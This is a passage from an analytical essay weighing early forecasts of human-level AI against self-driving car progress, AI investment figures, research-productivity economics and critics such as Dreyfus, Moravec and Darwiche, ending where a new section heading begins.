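Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, many in the form "no earlier than" a given year, and he has reviewed them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reviews 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. By Brooks's count, none of the 18 that had fallen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

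He judges his own predictions more leniently. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he did not expect before 2032. But he doesn't count this as a miss, because Waymo's staff can advise the cars remotely and because Waymo often changes where passengers get in or out. His complaint about remote staff is a fair criticism of the companies, which had promised cars that needed no such help and don't publish how often they use it. But a passenger can now get into an empty car and ride across the city, which most people in 2018 would have called a driverless taxi, so his prediction was about eight years too pessimistic.

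Brooks's prediction about 50 cities looks much safer. He declared it correct in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because he expected Waymo to have 10 cities by the end of that year and thought it could not reach 50 in 2027. Waymo has expanded faster than he assumed, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

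Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It served 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and a launch in Las Vegas brought the total to 15, with more than 4,000 cars (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Infobae, 2026, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*). Most are in California, where the state regulator's data show 1.53 million rides in September. According to the same data, Waymo drives nearly half its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

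Waymo's driverless service is a real business, but a small part of American driving. It added about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every 15,000 miles that Americans drove. Most of its cities get little snow, and it began opening to the public in snowy Denver only in September 2026, as Compton reports. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around roadworks, although Dickmanns's drives, and most of Navlab 5's, had been on freeways.

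The cars also depend on people. Remote staff respond to their requests for help, and Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, this dependence caused delays. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they cross. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. An unusual situation can leave a whole fleet needing help at once, so the company needs enough staff to handle peak demand.

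Other American companies are far behind. General Motors suspended its Cruise service in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and shut it down in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla began its Austin service in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk said that October that Tesla would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke only of doubling the fleet. In mid-2026 Brooks, a harsh critic of Musk, wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a human driver on board or in a car following it.

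In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was about as large as Waymo in late 2025. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of that year, and more than 250,000 a week at its peak. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets, and WeRide also operates in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese companies publish much less about crashes than Waymo does, so their figures are better evidence of scale than of safety.

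### Do the cars crash less than people do?

Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the areas where it operates. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, with these results:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
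| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. They imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, which found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and a second, which covered 56.7 million miles.

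Waymo chose the method, so outside checks matter. The best one comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers and its injury-crash rate 81 per cent below.

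The city results are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, and both figures are approximate. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and busier neighbourhoods have more crashes.

Critics object that the average human driver is an easy standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addresses this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with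 modern safety features. No comparable study covers sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Some of Waymo's assumptions also favour its cars, though not by enough to explain the result. The company raises the human injury rate to account for the injury crashes that people fail to report, about 32 per cent of the total. Without that correction, the gap shrinks from 82 per cent to about 74. An empty taxi has nobody inside to get hurt, which also lowers Waymo's injury rate. But the number of crashes that set off an airbag is 82 per cent lower too, and an airbag can inflate whether or not anyone is hurt.

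It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data*, an article on the Phoenix service, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed him. RAND's calculation ignores fault, so after one death Waymo would need about 435 million miles, and more if there have been others. At its current pace it could reach that distance in spring 2027. There is already strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate.

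### Twenty-five years from demonstration to service

Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, between 2005 and 2015. By the time he recalled this, he thought commercial vehicles were probably five or ten years away. The first forecast was at least five years too early, and the second was about right. The first was still respectable for a prediction made when the computer could not yet work the brakes, and it was much better than the predictions the executives made twenty years later with far more evidence.

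In 2019 Brooks argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could surely drive a car, so human-level AI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. Urmson, who used to lead Google's project, had said that the cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads. From this estimate and the delays so far, Brooks concluded that predictions of human-level AI for 2029 or even 2050 were probably much too early.

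The first step is sound under Nilsson's employment test, because many jobs involve driving. The second confuses what a machine can do with how fast people adopt it. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that the 30 to 50 years referred to cars that can drive anywhere, and such cars still don't exist. But Waymo's public service opened the year after this exchange. Replacing the vehicles on the road takes decades however good the software is, so Urmson's estimate was a poor guide to when machines would be able to drive.

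Driving is better evidence for the argument's claim about conventional AI than translation or dictation. Within three decades, and without copying a brain, engineers solved much of a difficult physical task on which passengers' lives depend. A forecaster who predicted in 1998 that there would be driverless taxis by the 2020s would have been right.

But the demonstrations gave little support to that date. After Navlab 5's 98 per cent, the wait could still have been ten years or fifty, because nobody knew how quickly failures would become rarer or what methods would be needed to handle them. Driving is also only part of one occupation on Nilsson's list, and after 25 more years of work machines could do it only in certain places. If other jobs take as long to go from a good demonstration to a working service, human-level AI within a few decades requires either progress on nearly all of them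 at the same time or a method that shortens the wait for many of them at once.

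## Would more funding bring human-level AI sooner?

To reach human level within a few decades, machines would have to improve at nearly all occupations at once. The argument's premise about money is that successful products would pay for this, because their earnings fund more research. This premise combines two claims, that funding would rise and that more funding would shorten the wait. The first could be true without the second if, for instance, the field needed a new theory and more money didn't help anyone find it.

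### Why expect funding to rise?

Moravec and Shakirov expected products such as household robots and translation software to pay for further research. Rivalry can also increase funding, because a company afraid of coming second may spend heavily before it has much to sell. Governments compete too. In the 1980s Japan had its Fifth Generation project, and DARPA had its large Strategic Computing programme.

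But the expert-systems boom also had successful products and rivalry, and still ended in a winter. In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) compares that boom with the current one. In the 1980s, companies such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold "shells", expert systems without the rules, but customers wanted finished systems because collecting the expert knowledge was the expensive part. None of the four best-known companies in this business still exists.

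Senator also points out that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnosed illnesses well did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things. A narrow system can therefore solve a hard problem and still earn little, which weakens the link between technical success and funding.

He sees some of the same signs today. By 2024, 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function, but a project at MIT reported that 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. Researchers have also crowded into work on large language models. At the main American AI conference, the number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. A major difference is the supply of specialised hardware. In the 1980s, manufacturers made specialised computers in small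 numbers, mostly for research laboratories, and cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them. Some of the world's richest companies now make AI chips.

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", the technology disappoints people and funding collapses. In "realism", enthusiasm fades gradually as people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for a gradual deflation and thinks that is the most likely outcome.

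Technical progress can continue through a funding bust. Database companies absorbed the methods of expert systems, and the number of AI researchers grew through the first AI winter. But a lost decade could still make a forecast with a specific date wrong. By 2005, two funding booms had ended in collapse, so forecasters had little reason to count on steady growth.

### How much have companies spent?

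Funding rose by far more than the forecasters suggested, but the long-run increase is hard to measure because figures from different periods cover different things. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, an increase of about 85 times after inflation. But the later figure includes takeovers, in which the money goes to a company's previous owners and doesn't necessarily pay for research.

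Capital spending by the largest technology companies, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and electrical equipment, is easier to follow. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. Their total for the first nine months of 2026 was more than $515 billion, roughly a quarter of all the capital spending in their history.

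| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These totals are a poor measure of research spending. They include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and they don't separate chips from buildings. Much of the computing power will serve customers. Researchers' salaries are mostly missing, because companies usually count pay as a running cost. The totals show how fast companies are adding computing power, but not how much of it researchers will use to look for better methods.

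### Who paid for it?

Most of the money came from products other than those in the original argument. According to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), the companies' advertising, consumer and retail businesses are supporting their spending on AI. Self-driving cars have contributed almost nothing. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that the part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. Moravec expected revenue from robots to pay for better robots, but Alphabet's other businesses have been paying for Waymo's driverless taxis.

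The forecasters could reply that narrow AI did make money, since web search and product recommendations use techniques from AI research, as Senator notes. This is a fair point, but it supports only the general premise that narrow AI would be profitable. Anyone who expected in 2005 that sales of dictation software would finance human-level AI had the wrong market in mind.

AI itself now brings in a lot of revenue. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's cloud division, which rents computing to other businesses, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $30.7 billion. Its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, and Google credited demand for AI. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48 per cent. But these figures don't show that AI products are profitable, because a start-up that rents chips to train a model adds to cloud revenue even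 if nobody ever pays to use the model.

### What did researchers expect from more money?

In March 2009, people who were trying to build human-level AI answered a survey question about whether a huge increase in funding would help. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. Most of the others led research at independent organisations or technology companies. Seventeen of the 21 said they were doing AI research at the time.

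The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a child in the third year of primary school, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. For each, they gave a best guess and a range of dates, first with normal funding and then with massive extra funding.

According to the summary in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. When respondents assumed an extra $100 billion in funding, their dates moved by only a few years.

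The small shift is harder to interpret because some questionnaires mistakenly said $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Companies had already spent $1 billion on AI in a single year in the 1980s. With only 21 people in the survey, the misprint could have noticeably affected the result. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), the organisers' magazine summary of the survey, also gives the sum as $100 billion a year, which is much more than a single payment of that size.

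Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and that money could not produce such breakthroughs. Others expected funders to choose badly, and cited the Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that had failed because it followed one approach. One said that each generation of research tools is built using the previous one, so even a crash programme would have to wait for the tools to mature. Several thought massive funding would slow the field, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Several recommended giving modest sums to many groups with different ideas.

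Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were probably sincere, because the respondents would have benefited most from the money. But most respondents favoured designs that combined many techniques, and a government trying to build human-level AI might well have funded other approaches. Their doubts may have been partly about who would get the money.

The dates also need caution because, as AI Impacts points out, people who attend a conference on building general intelligence are probably unusually optimistic about it. In a 2006 poll on when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 per cent of academic AI researchers answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never". These answers are much more pessimistic, although the goal is harder than passing the Turing test.

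Companies have since tested the respondents' main claim. In 2026 the four large technology companies plan to spend about seven times the imagined $100 billion, or four to five times after adjusting for inflation, although only part of this is for research. The Transformer partly fits the respondents' account, since eight people designed it. But its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run, so a few gifted theorists without large computers could not have taken it very far. The respondents were thinking mainly about paying researchers, and they underestimated how much computing power would help.

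### Hanson's case for diminishing returns

Hanson was just as sceptical about large investments in research. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defended his claim that brain emulation would come long before human-level conventional AI. Critics had argued that emulated researchers could finish conventional AI almost immediately, because millions of them could work at enormous speed. His answer applies equally to a government or company that hires more human researchers.

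Doubling the number of researchers in a field, he argued, probably doubles the number of papers, but useful progress grows much less. In the cases where people have measured the relationship, it looks more like a square root:

speed of progress = constant × √(number of researchers)

Doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and multiplying it by a hundred makes progress ten times as fast. If human-level AI is 300 years away at the current pace, the middle of Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries, a hundredfold increase in researchers would cut the wait to 30 years.

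That assumes the new researchers all start at once. If the field instead grows steadily to a hundred times its size over 20 years, it makes as much progress in those 20 years as it would have made in about 78 years at the old pace. The remaining 222 years' worth takes another 22 years at ten times the old pace, so the total is about 42 years. Even with steeply diminishing returns, a large enough rise in funding could bring human-level AI within a few decades.

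The square root alone would not have defeated Hanson's critics either. They imagined research going a hundred billion times faster, so that three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Taking the square root still gives a speed-up of more than 300,000, and the three centuries pass in about eight hours. Hanson therefore needed other reasons to resist the conclusion, and he gave several:

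- Most innovation doesn't come from formal research, so a larger research budget affects only part of it. Suppose that formal research accounts for a quarter of progress. Making that quarter ten times as fast raises the total speed to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 = 3.25 times the old one, and 300 years becomes 92 instead of 30.
- Innovations in different fields help each other, so a field that gets much more money still has to wait for the rest of the economy.
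- If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster. The evidence shows at most a modest effect.
- Computers would probably improve more slowly in future than in the past, and AI depends partly on them.

His point about formal research is stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI. Hidden Markov models, phrase-based translation and the Transformer all came from research groups at universities or companies. Practical experience seems to have mattered more for self-driving cars, which had to encounter unusual situations on real roads.

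He was right that hardware would improve more slowly, but for more than a decade companies have largely made up for this by buying more of it.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Hanson's square root describes what happens when more people work on a problem at the same time. Progress may also slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this slowdown across several industries, using a simple equation:

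growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up this rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about one-eighteenth as much. Research productivity in chips therefore halved roughly every ten years.

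A passage quoted by MIT Sloan extends the result to the American economy. Research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 per cent a year, just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Some of any rise in research funding therefore only prevents a slowdown, and growth in AI budgets at that rate would not be enough reason to predict faster progress.

Hanson's effect may explain part of this result. If progress in chips grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times as many researchers should produce only about 4.2 times as much progress. Overcrowding would then have cut productivity by a factor of about four, and ideas becoming harder to find would have cut it by another factor of about four.

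Some economists also question the measure. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a fixed number of researchers should be expected to produce a constant percentage of growth. Bloom and colleagues count going from a million components on a chip to two million as the same achievement as going from a billion to two billion, though the second adds a thousand times as many components. An OECD chapter notes that many researchers don't use this framing. It also explains that the "effective number of researchers" is calculated from research spending, which includes equipment, so it isn't a count of people.

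Nobody has a reliable figure for how much more research effort improves AI software. One common measure, the "returns to R&D", describes how much more efficiently AI programs use computing when research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises the existing estimates for using flawed data and models.

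The answer will matter even more if AI systems start doing the research, because buying more computers would then also add researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today, though it might not keep accelerating, because the easiest improvements would run out. This is close to the scenario Hanson rejected, but with AI systems instead of emulated brains.

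### New ideas or larger runs?

Developers have used much of the extra money to train known kinds of model on more computers. This works, but each further improvement costs more. In an early example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working programs it wrote from about 65 to 75 per cent, which cut failures from about 35 to 25 per cent. If every tenfold increase removed the same proportion of the remaining failures, halving the failure rate would take more than a hundred times the money. Better methods have since made a given level of performance much cheaper.

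The formula Ho and colleagues fitted to language models gives a rough estimate of each factor's contribution. The computing used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold each year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.33, so the remaining factor of about 3.8 must come from developers paying for more chips and longer runs.

| Source of progress | Gain in capability per year | Share of total |
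|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 0.297 | 52% |
| More chips and longer runs | 0.168 × ln 3.8 = 0.22 | 39% |
| Cheaper chips | 0.168 × ln 1.33 = 0.05 | 8% |

On these figures, language models would have improved about 60 per cent as fast if spending on training had stayed level, and ten years of progress would have taken about 16. That is a bigger difference than the few years that the AGI-09 respondents expected. The extra spending probably also paid for some of the better algorithms, because researchers need expensive computers to find out which ideas work. But the estimate depends on Ho and colleagues' uncertain figure for how much models gain from extra computing.

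It also applies only to language models, where developers already had a method that improved with scale. The important ideas came before the huge capital budgets. Senator dates the breakthrough in computer vision to 2012 and the Transformer to 2017. The same money would not have given a laboratory the Transformer in 1985. The effect of funding therefore depends on what researchers already know how to do, and in 2005 the forecasters could not tell whether a method that improved with scale was close.

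### Can spending keep growing?

If each equal gain in capability takes the same multiple of computing power, steady progress requires spending to keep multiplying. This is already straining the largest companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion. It issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's future commitments total $1.08 trillion, some extending past 2031. After the results, Alphabet's market value fell by nearly $500 billion in a day.

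The supply of computing also limits research. A data centre needs chips, memory, a building and electricity, and a delay with any of these can hold up the rest. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. A popular product can also leave researchers with fewer chips, even if it brings in revenue. Meta, for example, has warned investors that its new Muse app needs an enormous amount of computing.

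Bank of America expects spending to keep growing. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), the bank estimates that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. That would be at most about 60 per cent more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, a slower increase than the 84 per cent in the year to the third quarter.

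If spending on training also grew by 60 per cent a year and chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate, the computing used for the largest runs would roughly double each year instead of growing fivefold. By Ho and colleagues' formula, language models would then improve about a quarter more slowly than they do now. If spending stopped growing, they would improve about 40 per cent more slowly. Both estimates assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful if researchers have fewer new computers for their experiments.

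## Does success at separate tasks show that general ability is near?

Extra money brings human-level AI closer only if the systems it pays for are steps towards general ability. The forecasters assumed these systems were. They saw machines translate, take dictation and steer cars, and concluded that machines able to do nearly everything else were a few decades away.

In people, skill at one task is fairly good evidence of other abilities. Someone who can translate a contract can almost certainly also give directions, shop for dinner and learn a new job. A translation program from 2005 could do none of these things, so its skill at translation was much weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's would be.

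### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the inference the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. He defined it, as quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), as the assumption that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

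The monkey gets closer to the moon as it climbs, and a taller tree would take it closer still. But tree climbing has a limit, and measuring how high the monkey has climbed won't reveal it. Similarly, a falling word error rate shows that a speech recogniser is getting better at transcription, but not whether its methods could ever do the rest of a receptionist's job. Dreyfus thought the obstacle would be common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

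Some AI researchers replied with ridicule. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play table tennis. Robots have since played table tennis, which counts against Dreyfus as a forecaster, but the first-step objection doesn't depend on any particular machine failing.

A different weakness of the objection is that it provides no way to tell which first steps lead nowhere. In 1990 a language model was one component of IBM's mediocre translation system, and today's general models developed from that idea. Dreyfus gave a good reason to give an early success little weight until somebody knows how far the method can go, but he did not show that every method has a low limit.

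### Moravec's paradox

Moravec, who made the fullest case for the forecast, also gave one of the best reasons to doubt it. He observed that computers can fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around is very hard and may be impossible. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) describes a more general pattern, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. In the 1950s, computers could already multiply ten-digit numbers, which people find hard to do in their heads. Software took until the 2010s to match people at the easy task of drawing a box around every cat in a photograph.

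Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for about a billion years, so people do both well and without effort. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person must concentrate hard to calm the pool before the ripples can form, whereas a machine can calculate without a pool.

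If he was right, forecasters can't judge how close machines are to human level by how impressive the machines' achievements would be in a person. Researchers in the 1960s made this mistake about chess. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalls that they thought anything able to play chess had to be smart, so a machine that solved chess could do anything. He says researchers with long experience react differently to such a success because they can list the simplifications that made the problem easier. Board games, for example, have fixed rules, a clear winner and no hidden pieces, and a program can practise them millions of times.

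A similar mistake is still easy to make. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably, now or soon, automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell objects that this vastly underestimates unconscious thought. A driver can see in under a second that a child is about to run into the road, but that judgement draws on years of experience with children.

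Moravec's theory also gave him a reason for optimism. If perception and movement are the hard part for machines, progress in recognising speech and driving on roads is stronger evidence for the argument than a victory at chess. This is reasonable, and it supports two of the argument's three standard examples. But following a motorway lane requires only a small part of what a one-year-old can do, so most of the hard part remains undone.

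### Darwiche: fitted functions and animal abilities

By 2017 deep learning had made great progress on perception, but Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that even this was no sign of human-level intelligence. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) compares two ways to make a computer recognise a dog wearing a hat. In the "model-based" approach, programmers give the computer knowledge about dogs and hats to reason from. In the "function-based" approach, they start with a formula that takes pixels as input and gives the label "dog" as output, then adjust it until it fits many labelled pictures, much as a student fits a curve to measurements in a physics laboratory.

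Neural networks take the function-based approach, and Darwiche gave three reasons for their success. Engineers had become better at fitting functions because they had more data, faster computers and better statistical techniques. They had found useful tasks for which a fairly simple function is good enough. They had also lowered their standards. Early translation researchers measured how far a program fell short of a human translator, but a person reading a foreign web page is satisfied with any translation that is better than none. He concluded that the recent successes were better evidence about the tasks than about neural networks.

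Darwiche added that the tasks "barely rise to the level of abilities possessed by many animals". Eagles see better than any machine, cats find their way better than self-driving cars, and dogs respond to speech, but none of them has human intelligence. Some readers objected that no animal can play Go, whereas Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at it. He answered that AlphaGo was more than a fitted function, because it combined neural networks with search and other techniques that researchers had been developing for at least fifty years.

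The comparison with animals was always weak for translation, since animals can't translate at all. Darwiche's point about standards was fair in 2017 but no longer holds. By 2025 the best translation systems were beating professional translators in most of the language pairs that WMT tested. Darwiche also doubted that deep-learning systems could answer science questions as well as a competent middle-school pupil, and language models now pass much harder exams.

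Darwiche's central question was how far function fitting could go, and he left it open. A language model is a fitted function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. Fitting such functions to enough text has produced a far wider range of abilities than his paper suggests, although developers now combine it with other methods, as AlphaGo's did. Darwiche also reports the AI researcher Mike Wellman's comment that the surprising success of deep learning should remind people that advances in AI can come suddenly.

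### The AI effect

Defenders of the argument complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noted that once a program solves a problem, people stop treating the problem as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with a short version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, critics said it had only used brute force.

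This habit, which researchers call the AI effect, can hide real progress, but changing one's mind about a task is often justified. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to suspect that world-class chess required broad intelligence. Deep Blue won without it, so people learned that chess didn't require it. Bar-Hillel and Pierce had similarly tied translation and speech recognition to human-like understanding, and programs went on to do much of both tasks with little understanding. Critics can fairly say that Bar-Hillel and Pierce were wrong about what these tasks require, but because the tasks require less understanding than they thought, success at them is also weaker evidence of general ability.

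Darwiche made the reverse complaint, that the engineers had moved the goalposts by settling for a rough idea of what a page is about instead of human-quality translation. Both complaints are harder to make if people agree on a test in advance and keep to it, which is one advantage of Nilsson's employment test.

### Is general ability just a large collection of skills?

Another reply to Dreyfus is that there may be no single ability for narrow systems to lack. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, held this view of the human mind. *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, attributes the power of intelligence to "our vast diversity" rather than to one perfect principle. In an interview, Minsky similarly said that animals have no survival instinct, only a collection of mechanisms that each solve problems in particular situations.

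Hanson agrees that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. If so, every narrow success is progress toward general ability, because a machine with enough skills would have it. The monkey comparison then fails, because general ability is not something separate from those skills.

But this reply supports the claim that human-level AI will arrive eventually much more than the claim that it will arrive soon. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI takes 1,000 separate skills. If engineers master three per decade, mastering them all will take more than 3,000 years. Forecasters who accept Minsky's view can expect human-level AI within a few decades only if one method supplies many skills at once.

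### How much should three successes change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how strong the inference is. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI within 30 years. She thinks that good machine translation would appear with probability 0.9 if human-level AI is that close, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. After she sees good translation, her new probability is:

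(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27 per cent

Odds make it easier to add further successes. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If dictation and driving each count for as much as translation, the odds become 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.84, a probability of 46 per cent.

That calculation wrongly treats the three successes as independent, because all of them needed cheaper computers and relied on many of the same statistical methods. Once translation has succeeded, success at dictation and driving is likely whether or not human-level AI is near. Suppose each now has a probability of 0.95 if human-level AI is near and 0.85 if it isn't. Each success then multiplies the odds that human-level AI is near by only about 1.12.

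| What the forecaster has seen | Chance of human-level AI within 30 years |
|---|---|
| None of the three successes | 20% |
| Good translation | 27% |
| All three, treated as independent | 46% |
| All three, allowing for shared methods and hardware | 32% |

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.6, the chance of good translation in a world where human-level AI is far away. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia to translate well, so he would have chosen a much lower figure. With 0.1, good translation alone raises the forecast from 20 to 69 per cent. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus might choose 0.9, which leaves the forecast at 20 per cent. Translation programs improved for decades without much knowledge of the world, so a figure near the top of this range looks right in hindsight.

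Failures should count too. Moravec expected household robots that could dust and take out the rubbish by 2010. Suppose the chance of missing that date was 0.5 if human-level AI was near and 0.7 if it wasn't. The missed date then lowers the forecaster's probability that human-level AI is near from 32 per cent to 25. A forecaster who counts only the successes will set that probability too high, even if every success is genuine.

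### What nobody had shown in 2005

The three successes would have been much better evidence if a single system had achieved them, or if a system built for one task had learned another with little help. Nobody knew of such a system in 2005. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that can't apply what it has learned to a very different context, so people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure it after even a small change to the task. By that description, all the AI in practical use until very recently was clearly narrow, and no serious researcher claimed otherwise.

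Methods did carry over from one task to another, but people had to adapt them. IBM's researchers applied an idea from speech recognition to translation, but they had to gather new data and train a new program, which could not transcribe speech. A forecaster could reasonably expect engineers to repeat this process for other tasks, one at a time. That would have been slow, and few tasks had as many recorded examples as translation.

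The forecasters therefore had evidence that progress on narrow tasks would continue. They were guessing that this progress would somehow add up to general ability, though the guess turned out better than their evidence for it warranted.

### How predicting text teaches many tasks

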